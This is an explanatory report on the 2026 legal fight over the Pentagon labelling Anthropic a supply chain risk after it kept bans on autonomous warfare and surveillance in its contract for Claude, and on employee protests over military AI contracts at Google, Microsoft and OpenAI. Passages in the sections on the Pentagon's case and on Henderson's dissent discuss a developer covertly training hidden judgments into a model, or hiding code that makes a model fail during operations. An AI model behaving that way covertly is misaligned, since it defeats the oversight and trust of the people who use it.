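A government that dislikes a supplier's limits can buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. In February and March 2026 the US government went much further. It threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. It also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

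### From negotiation to ultimatum

The Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael argued about the two bans by email and traded draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these private talks remained respectful.

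Besides citing its doubts about Claude's reliability and about surveillance law, Anthropic said that giving up the two bans would "contradict our deeply held values".

Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth saying his department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity.

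The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made matters worse. Bot Mutiny cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the part its technology played in the operation. This appears to be the executive's question that Michael later held against the company, writing that it raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The record does not establish what the executive asked, so the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would ever have interfered.

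Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. The government does not dispute Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency.

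As an alternative, Hegseth warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs. It might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. The department never did, so no court has decided whether the act allows this.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, considered the two threats inconsistent because one treated Anthropic as essential and the other treated it as a danger. They are not quite contradictory, since a government's dependence on a supplier can be a reason to fear it. But the Pentagon later argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models, and a company forced to cooperate would have more reason to do that.

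Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

### The orders of 27 February

President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, although he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. He wrote that "major civil and criminal consequences" would follow if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

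A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have forced Amazon to choose between selling cloud services to the Pentagon and running Claude on its computers. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose it, but he did not withdraw the order.

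Agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS", meaning on the president's orders.

Michael's four-page memo giving the formal justification was dated Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The law firm Jones Walker explains that there were two designation letters, each based on a different statute.

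### The Pentagon's case

Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company cannot do either once it has delivered the model. By 24 March he had dropped the claim, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Their remaining argument is better. A military that relies on AI needs new models, and Anthropic, which trains them, could build its own moral and policy judgments into the next Claude "preemptively and surreptitiously", whatever the contract allowed. The Pentagon's own tests might miss this, because nobody can fully inspect how a language model reaches its answers.

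Anthropic could also decline to supply the next version. If it did so during a war, the military would have to keep using an ageing model or rebuild its systems around another company's. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude in 2026, even though it had chosen the date itself. A commander therefore has good reason to prefer a supplier that has already agreed to every lawful use.

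Ending the department's own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from the software that contractors build for the military. Lin replied that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so it might not have covered every use of Claude.

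The final argument is that officials who order a military operation are accountable to the president and, through elections, to the public, while Amodei is not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, made this argument in August. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

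This objection is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual missions, but weaker against a restriction that both sides can read before they sign, because the government can refuse the deal. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two bans since it began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and may have come to regret it.

### Two laws and two courts

The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, and a company that objects has to challenge each in a different court.

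| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011, for the Pentagon | 2018, for purchasing across the federal government |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Main check on the government | A written decision that milder measures will not work, with an explanation to Congress | Notice to the company and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
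| Where a company sues | A federal district court | Directly in the appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the 2018 law as rarely used. The judges therefore had few earlier cases to guide them.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. In August she ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. Congress had written that law against enemies who hide malicious code or other defects in military systems, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining basis was its distrust of Anthropic, and Lin found that a supplier does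 not become a potential adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on terms.

She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions and that those actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the statements.

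Much of the evidence came from the officials' own statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric in their posts. Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The restrictions had already existed for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain.

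The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. It also asked why it would have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company for speaking. Lin inferred from the same negotiations that the publicity had provoked officials, because they were close to a deal by email while they were punishing Anthropic in public.

The emails could also mean that Hegseth wanted the designation as a bargaining tool. In that case, Anthropic's refusal caused the designation, as the government maintained, but the stated fear of sabotage was still not the real reason. Lin separately found that the security justification appeared to be a pretext, partly because the Pentagon had changed it during the lawsuit.

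Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, because the company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access if someone had asked. Lin relied on several rulings from the appeals court in Washington, including one from nine days earlier. In that case the Pentagon had labelled the sensor maker Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the judges required the Pentagon to give Hesai notice and a chance to respond.

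The Pentagon had not followed § 3252 either. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss milder measures. The Pentagon's regulations also assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She found that it was free to choose its supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not supported it well enough.

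### The ruling in Washington

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit seemed sympathetic to the government early in the case. On 8 April, three of its judges refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case continued. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust could justify Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

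On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049), Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Bot Mutiny sets out its reasoning. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The company could therefore manipulate Claude in the statutory sense, even with "noble intentions", because, Katsas wrote, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

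The wording supports this reading. Congress used "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one. It also placed "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which suggests that it required a bad motive only where it meant to.

The majority also accepted how Hegseth had made his decision. In its view, once he had identified the risk, he could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. It considered any failure to warn Anthropic beforehand harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth declined on 3 June to reconsider. That reasoning is less convincing because Hegseth had publicly announced the decision as "final" in February, and an official who has done that is less likely to change his mind than one who hears the objections first.

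### Why the courts differed

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. A company that openly limits its product may be a risk under the other law, which covers manipulation, but not under § 3252, which concerns adversaries and subversion.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the statutes do not explain that disagreement. Both accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy. Lin found that this speech had provoked the government, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The appeals judges had leaned that way since April, when they called the refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's determination (order published in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines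 to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin considered a designation, Trump's order to the whole government and Hegseth's boycott, and the last two had little to do with the security of military computers. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to explain by a contract dispute. But both courts relied on Michael's reasoning and on events of the same few weeks, so they also drew different inferences from much of the same evidence.

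### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that Anthropic did not fall within the definition in § 4713. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* omits the word "not", which reverses her view.) She began by interpreting "manipulate" in light of the words around it, as lawyers often do with a broad word in a list. Those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She reasoned that "manipulate" therefore means an intentionally subversive and deceptive act, and does not include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

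Suppose one supplier hides code in a model so that it fails during certain operations. Another writes into its contract that its model will not help with mass surveillance of Americans, then trains the model to refuse. Henderson would count only the first supplier as a supply chain risk, but both can qualify under the majority's reading. That reading might even cover a company that announces it will stop supporting an old program, since that also takes a function away from the customer. The government would still have to find a risk to national security, but judges seldom overrule it on that question.

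She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI is one of the replacements. If its safeguards blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful, OpenAI would be denying a function of its product far more directly than Anthropic could with Claude Gov.

### Appeals, the removal of Claude and Mythos

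*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still weighing its options on the day it lost. On 13 October it asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no evidence of hostility or bad motive. It objects that Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with one sentence about urgency. It also argues that an American company has received less protection than groups the government accuses of terrorism, which earlier rulings entitled to notice and a chance to respond.

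The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, but the disagreement with Lin gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

On 2 April, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the ruling from Washington. Appeals over the two rulings could last for years, according to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny.

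The Pentagon went ahead with removing Claude without waiting for the courts. In early March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all the department's systems, a deadline they missed by about a month. Lin's injunction could not prevent the removal because it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, so Anthropic could win every appeal and still not get its military customers back.

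Meanwhile the government wanted another Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed further cooperation. News reports in the District Court record indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies.

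The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if those reports are right, one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing the others. The government could have argued that using a model to search software for weaknesses is safer than relying on one in combat, because a refusal during a software search does not endanger troops. But it submitted no evidence to explain why it treated the models differently, and Lin concluded that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its products.

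### What a supplier may still refuse

A supplier may still decline the government's terms. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its restrictions, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to compel it. A supplier may also criticise the government, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that such advocacy is protected. But a company that speaks out while rejecting a contract term may now struggle to prove which of the two led to its exclusion.

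The government may stop buying from a supplier that keeps its limits. After the September ruling, it may also use § 4713 to keep the supplier's product out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors build. Other agencies could try the same, since the law covers purchasing across the government. Such an exclusion costs the supplier more than a lost contract because it also takes away sales through prime contractors.

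The government has admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's decision did not restore that order. A defence company can therefore use Claude for its payroll even if it must keep Claude out of targeting systems. Lin also found that Trump's ban across all agencies was unlawful retaliation, though a higher court could still disagree.

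This distinction matters financially to Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of orders would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. Although the law gives suppliers the same rights, one that depends on military contracts has much less freedom to refuse than one with large civilian sales, which can probably survive an exclusion limited to the Pentagon.

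### Did other suppliers change their terms?

Good evidence shows that Anthropic's customers reacted. More than a hundred businesses told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in military operations. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for a way to stop using it.

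Lin had ruled against the boycott, but after the D.C. Circuit's decision, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That goes beyond what the ruling requires, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a military project.

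Industry trade associations supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In a separate brief in California, trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to redesign products for the government. Their members feared that officials could treat them the same way without any "findings or process". Because these members want fewer risks in government work, the associations had an interest in describing the damage vividly, but the examples in Lin's record support their account.

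There is much less evidence that other AI developers weakened their usage policies out of fear. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" within hours of Hegseth's order, and Google accepted similar words in April. Both had seen what happened to Anthropic. But Hegseth had demanded this language from every supplier in January, and he said in February that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. They might have signed the same terms even if he had never designated anyone.

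OpenAI obtained stronger wording against domestic surveillance three days after the orders against Anthropic. This suggests that officials would accept some limits from a supplier that had conceded the general principle. It does not show what OpenAI would have demanded if Anthropic's refusal had cost it only a contract. The drafts that OpenAI and Google exchanged with the Pentagon before and after 27 February would be better evidence, because they could show whether either company dropped a demand that week.

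## What has employee dissent achieved?

The Pentagon pressed suppliers to drop their limits, but some of the suppliers' employees urged them to keep those limits or refuse military work altogether. Only one campaign, at Google in 2018, led a company to give up a military contract. Microsoft in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 made smaller concessions after staff protests, but both also faced outside pressure. The other campaigns have not changed a contract so far.

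| Campaign | Demand | Support | Tactics | Company's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | End Maven and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signatures | Letter, about a dozen resignations | Let the contract expire, published AI Principles | Palantir took over the work; Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 but kept its reviews |
| Microsoft, Army headset, 2019 | Cancel the contract and stop weapons work | More than 50 signatures at first | Open letter | Refused | The Army placed a much larger order in 2021 |
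| No Tech for Apartheid, Google and Amazon, from 2021 | End Project Nimbus | More than 390 signatures in 2021 | Letters, sit-ins | Google dismissed about 50 people, by the group's count | Nimbus continues |
| No Azure for Apartheid, Microsoft, 2024–25 | Stop serving the Israeli military | 1,527 signatures | Petition, disrupted events, office occupation | Dismissals, then an outside review | Microsoft disabled some services for one unit |
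| Joint letter, OpenAI and Google, February 2026 | Refuse terms that allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | More than 600 signatures | Open letter | OpenAI signed the same day | OpenAI added surveillance limits three days later |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | About 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Letter, resignations | Signed the agreement | No known change to the contract |
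| Google DeepMind union, 2026 | End US and Israeli military use, let staff refuse projects | 98% of union members who voted | Request for recognition | Declined, offered talks | Undecided |

### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video. Employees responded in April with a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They also warned that the contract would make it harder to recruit. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 people signed the letter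 and a dozen resigned. *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (Gizmodo, 2018) describes these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

The Intercept (2018) reported that on 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff the company would not renew the 18-month contract when it ended in March 2019. A week later Pichai published the AI Principles, which contained the pledge on weapons and surveillance. The pledge was narrower than the employees had asked for, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

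There is good evidence that the protest caused the decision. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But giving way also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first and Google could let it expire instead of breaking it.

The Pentagon lost very little when Google's Maven contract ended. Palantir took over the work, and American forces used Maven seven months later in the October 2019 raid in Syria. The protest had more effect inside Google. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. The internal reviews that began with those principles continued after the weapons pledge ended, and one of them came before Google's exit from the drone contest in February 2026.

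### Microsoft's headset and Project Nimbus

In November 2018 Microsoft won a US Army contract worth about $480 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The following February more than 50 employees published a letter asking the company to cancel the contract. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused within days, saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Employees who objected could ask for a transfer.

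The Army agreed in 2021 to buy headsets from Microsoft for up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea. Microsoft handed the programme over to the defence company Anduril in 2025, six years after the letter, and there is no sign that the letter contributed to the handover.

The No Tech for Apartheid campaign, which includes Google and Amazon employees as well as outside activists, has opposed Nimbus since 2021. In April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more in the following week. Google said all of them had disrupted work inside its buildings, which the campaign disputed. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". That year nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the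 company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024).

Google had become less tolerant of protest by then, but even managers who agreed with the protesters would have found the Nimbus contract much harder to leave than Maven because of its terms.

### Protest, press and leaks at Microsoft

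No Azure for Apartheid appears to have had more success. In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some services for an Israeli military unit. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* (2025) reports that 1,527 employees signed the campaign's petition, and that Microsoft dismissed four employees after activists occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company had dismissed others over earlier protests.

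The order of events suggests that press coverage influenced Microsoft more than the protests did. In May 2025, when the campaign was about a year old and the Associated Press had already published its investigation, Microsoft reported no evidence of wrongdoing. It ordered a second review nine days after the Guardian reported on the phone archive, before protesters occupied Smith's office.

But the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. Some of those sources may have been dissenters themselves, or the protests may have encouraged them to talk. The protests may also have made executives more afraid to ignore the new allegations. Amazon faced similar reports in 2024 and kept serving the army, but it was also bound by the Nimbus contract, so comparing the two companies can't isolate the effect of employee pressure, though Microsoft's internal emails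 from August 2025 might reveal it.

### Letters and a court brief in 2026

On 27 February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired, Google and OpenAI employees were circulating a joint letter. According to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, it asked both companies to refuse terms that could enable mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, and accused the government of playing the companies off against each other. OpenAI signed its agreement that day.

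Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the deal caused dissent inside OpenAI, at least one senior resignation and customer boycotts. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and the limits on domestic surveillance followed on 2 March. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a contract changing after employee dissent. But customers objected over the same few days, and OpenAI may have feared losing them more than losing staff.

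Some employees then tried to help a competitor in court. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports that 37 people from the two companies filed an amicus brief, in which outsiders try to persuade a court, hours after Anthropic sued on 9 March. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows that the employees signed in their personal capacities and filed a brief in the Washington case four days later. Anthropic won one case and lost the other, so the employees' support probably did not decide either.

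The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whom Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, had recruited. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he thought Google would not care if a hundred engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two, partly by contacting colleagues who had put a heart on his internal posts. He also sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and by Turner's account it went no further.

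In 2018 Dean and Hassabis had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, according to Transformer, a newsletter that published a shorter version of Turner's account. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed the Pentagon agreement, but doesn't think Dean made the threat. Dean left Google that summer, and Turner found no public evidence that the agreement was the reason. It is therefore still unknown whether Google would have changed course to keep its chief scientist.

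In late April, hundreds of employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, as first reported in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued that only refusal could guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harm. Their demand was broader than Anthropic's two bans, but it fits the problem because Google cannot see what happens on a classified network. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the request openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

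### Resignations and a union at Google DeepMind

In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon work and called the decision "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). More people left DeepMind in the autumn, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said Google seemed to be unable to veto the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them.

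Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she could not stay at a company that would help to kill people. She also said colleagues were afraid of retaliation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of the BBC's interviews. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

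Other employees stayed and tried to form a union. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted were in favour of seeking recognition, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, as Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports.

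Those talks failed to satisfy the unions. On 12 November they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Separately, it has let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

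Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind says employees may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law largely supports the company. If a union wins recognition through the committee, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but can decline to discuss anything else. The staff could therefore win their ballot and still need to strike, or threaten to, to influence military contracts.

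Liguori published her employment contract, which bars researchers from ever disparaging DeepMind, and this may already have led to a more modest change. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend the clause, including for people who have already signed it.

### What the law protects

American employees who protest against a military contract have little legal protection. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so Anthropic could invoke it against the Pentagon but its engineers could not invoke it against the company.

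The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union, but it excludes most managers. Asking for the right to refuse targeting work looks like a demand about working conditions, but asking the company to stop selling to Israel's army is harder to describe that way. Protection also depends on the form of the protest. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of strikers who had occupied a factory. Some of the employees Google dismissed in 2024 complained to the federal labour board that the company had punished protected activity, but a sit-in in an executive's office is a weak basis for such a claim.

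A federal whistleblower statute bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report a breach of law connected to the contract, gross waste, or a substantial danger to public safety. To be protected, employees must report to someone on a list that includes inspectors general, members of Congress and the company's own investigators, but not journalists. The former Google employee who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the Israeli army address relied on separate protections for reports that a company misled investors.

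Neither route helps much when the use is lawful. An engineer who learns that the military is using a model to rank targets may think this reckless, but under an "any lawful use" clause there may be no breach to report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

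Employees with a security clearance face further limits. They can take classified concerns to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees. They may commit a crime if they tell a journalist, or even their own chief executive if the executive lacks clearance. The government can also revoke a clearance, which usually ends the job, and judges have rarely reviewed the reasons since a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The OpenAI staff best placed to see misuse on a classified network are therefore among the least free to protest it.

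DeepMind's London staff have somewhat better protection. British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from properly reporting wrongdoing, so a lifelong ban on disparagement could not prevent such reports. The ban could still discourage a former employee from calling a lawful contract immoral.

### The case for defence work

Many people in the industry want to help the military. In June 2025 senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir joined the US Army Reserve as officers to advise it on technology. Smith argued in 2018 that the people who defend the United States should have the best technology available, and that a company that leaves the market loses its influence over how armies use the technology. Maven supports his second point, since Google had no say in the system after leaving the project.

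Executives also object to employees deciding foreign policy. Nadella said in 2019 that elected institutions should choose how to defend a democracy. The same year, Palantir's Alex Karp criticised Google's exit from Maven and wrote that technology executives should not make policy either. Karp's company had gained from that exit, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but nobody elected the 4,000 people who signed Google's letter, and they were a small minority even at Google.

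This argument is strongest against a demand that the whole company abandon a customer. It is weaker against employees who only want to withhold their own work, because the government can still hire someone else. Microsoft accepted that distinction when it offered transfers to people who objected to the headset. But a transfer is less useful to someone who trains a general-purpose model, because the same improvement can help a hospital and an army. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the things he had worked to improve might now be used to harm people "with not enough oversight".

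### Has dissent weakened since 2018?

By the simplest measure, the share of employees who sign, dissent at Google has weakened. Its parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and nearly 5% of them signed the Maven letter. The thousand signatures on the 2026 letter represent about half a percent of the more than 180,000 people Alphabet employed at the end of 2024. Google withdrew from Project Maven after the 2018 letter, while the 2026 letter delayed the signing of the agreement only briefly, if at all.

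However, the number of signatures is a poor measure of employees' opinions. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the agreement or the letter, because Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' leverage. Fewer people may be signing because fewer object, or because organising has become harder and riskier.

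Companies also have more reason to resist employee pressure. Google's 2025 Pentagon contract is worth up to $200 million, more than 20 times Maven's reported starting value. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without fear of punishment, but by April 2026 it had seen the government try to exclude Anthropic. Most of Google's competitors had also signed with the Pentagon, so an employee who left in protest had fewer places to go.

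Top AI researchers are still scarce, and employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind is worried enough about losing them to have avoided layoffs for years. Comparing resignations at DeepMind before and after April 2026 with those at a laboratory that had no new military agreement would show whether that worry is justified. Repeated anonymous staff surveys would show whether opinion has changed or only people's willingness to sign. The union ballot, if the committee orders it, will at least let staff vote anonymously, though some will vote for better pay rather than against the Pentagon.

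## What does the law require of a supplier in wartime?

Google DeepMind's union wants more from the company than the law requires. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how armies may fight. It binds states, armed groups and individuals, including technology companies' employees. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) explain in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* that, in principle, it imposes no obligations directly on the companies. An engineer can therefore commit a war crime even though her employer cannot breach the Geneva Conventions.

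States have a duty to prevent violations by the companies and people under their authority. They do this through national law, which creates most of a supplier's binding obligations.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What a supplier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States, armed groups, individuals | Prosecution of staff, loss of protection from attack |
| Weapons review | States | Rejection of its product |
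| Law on complicity in international crimes | Individuals, and companies in some countries | Prison for executives, fines |
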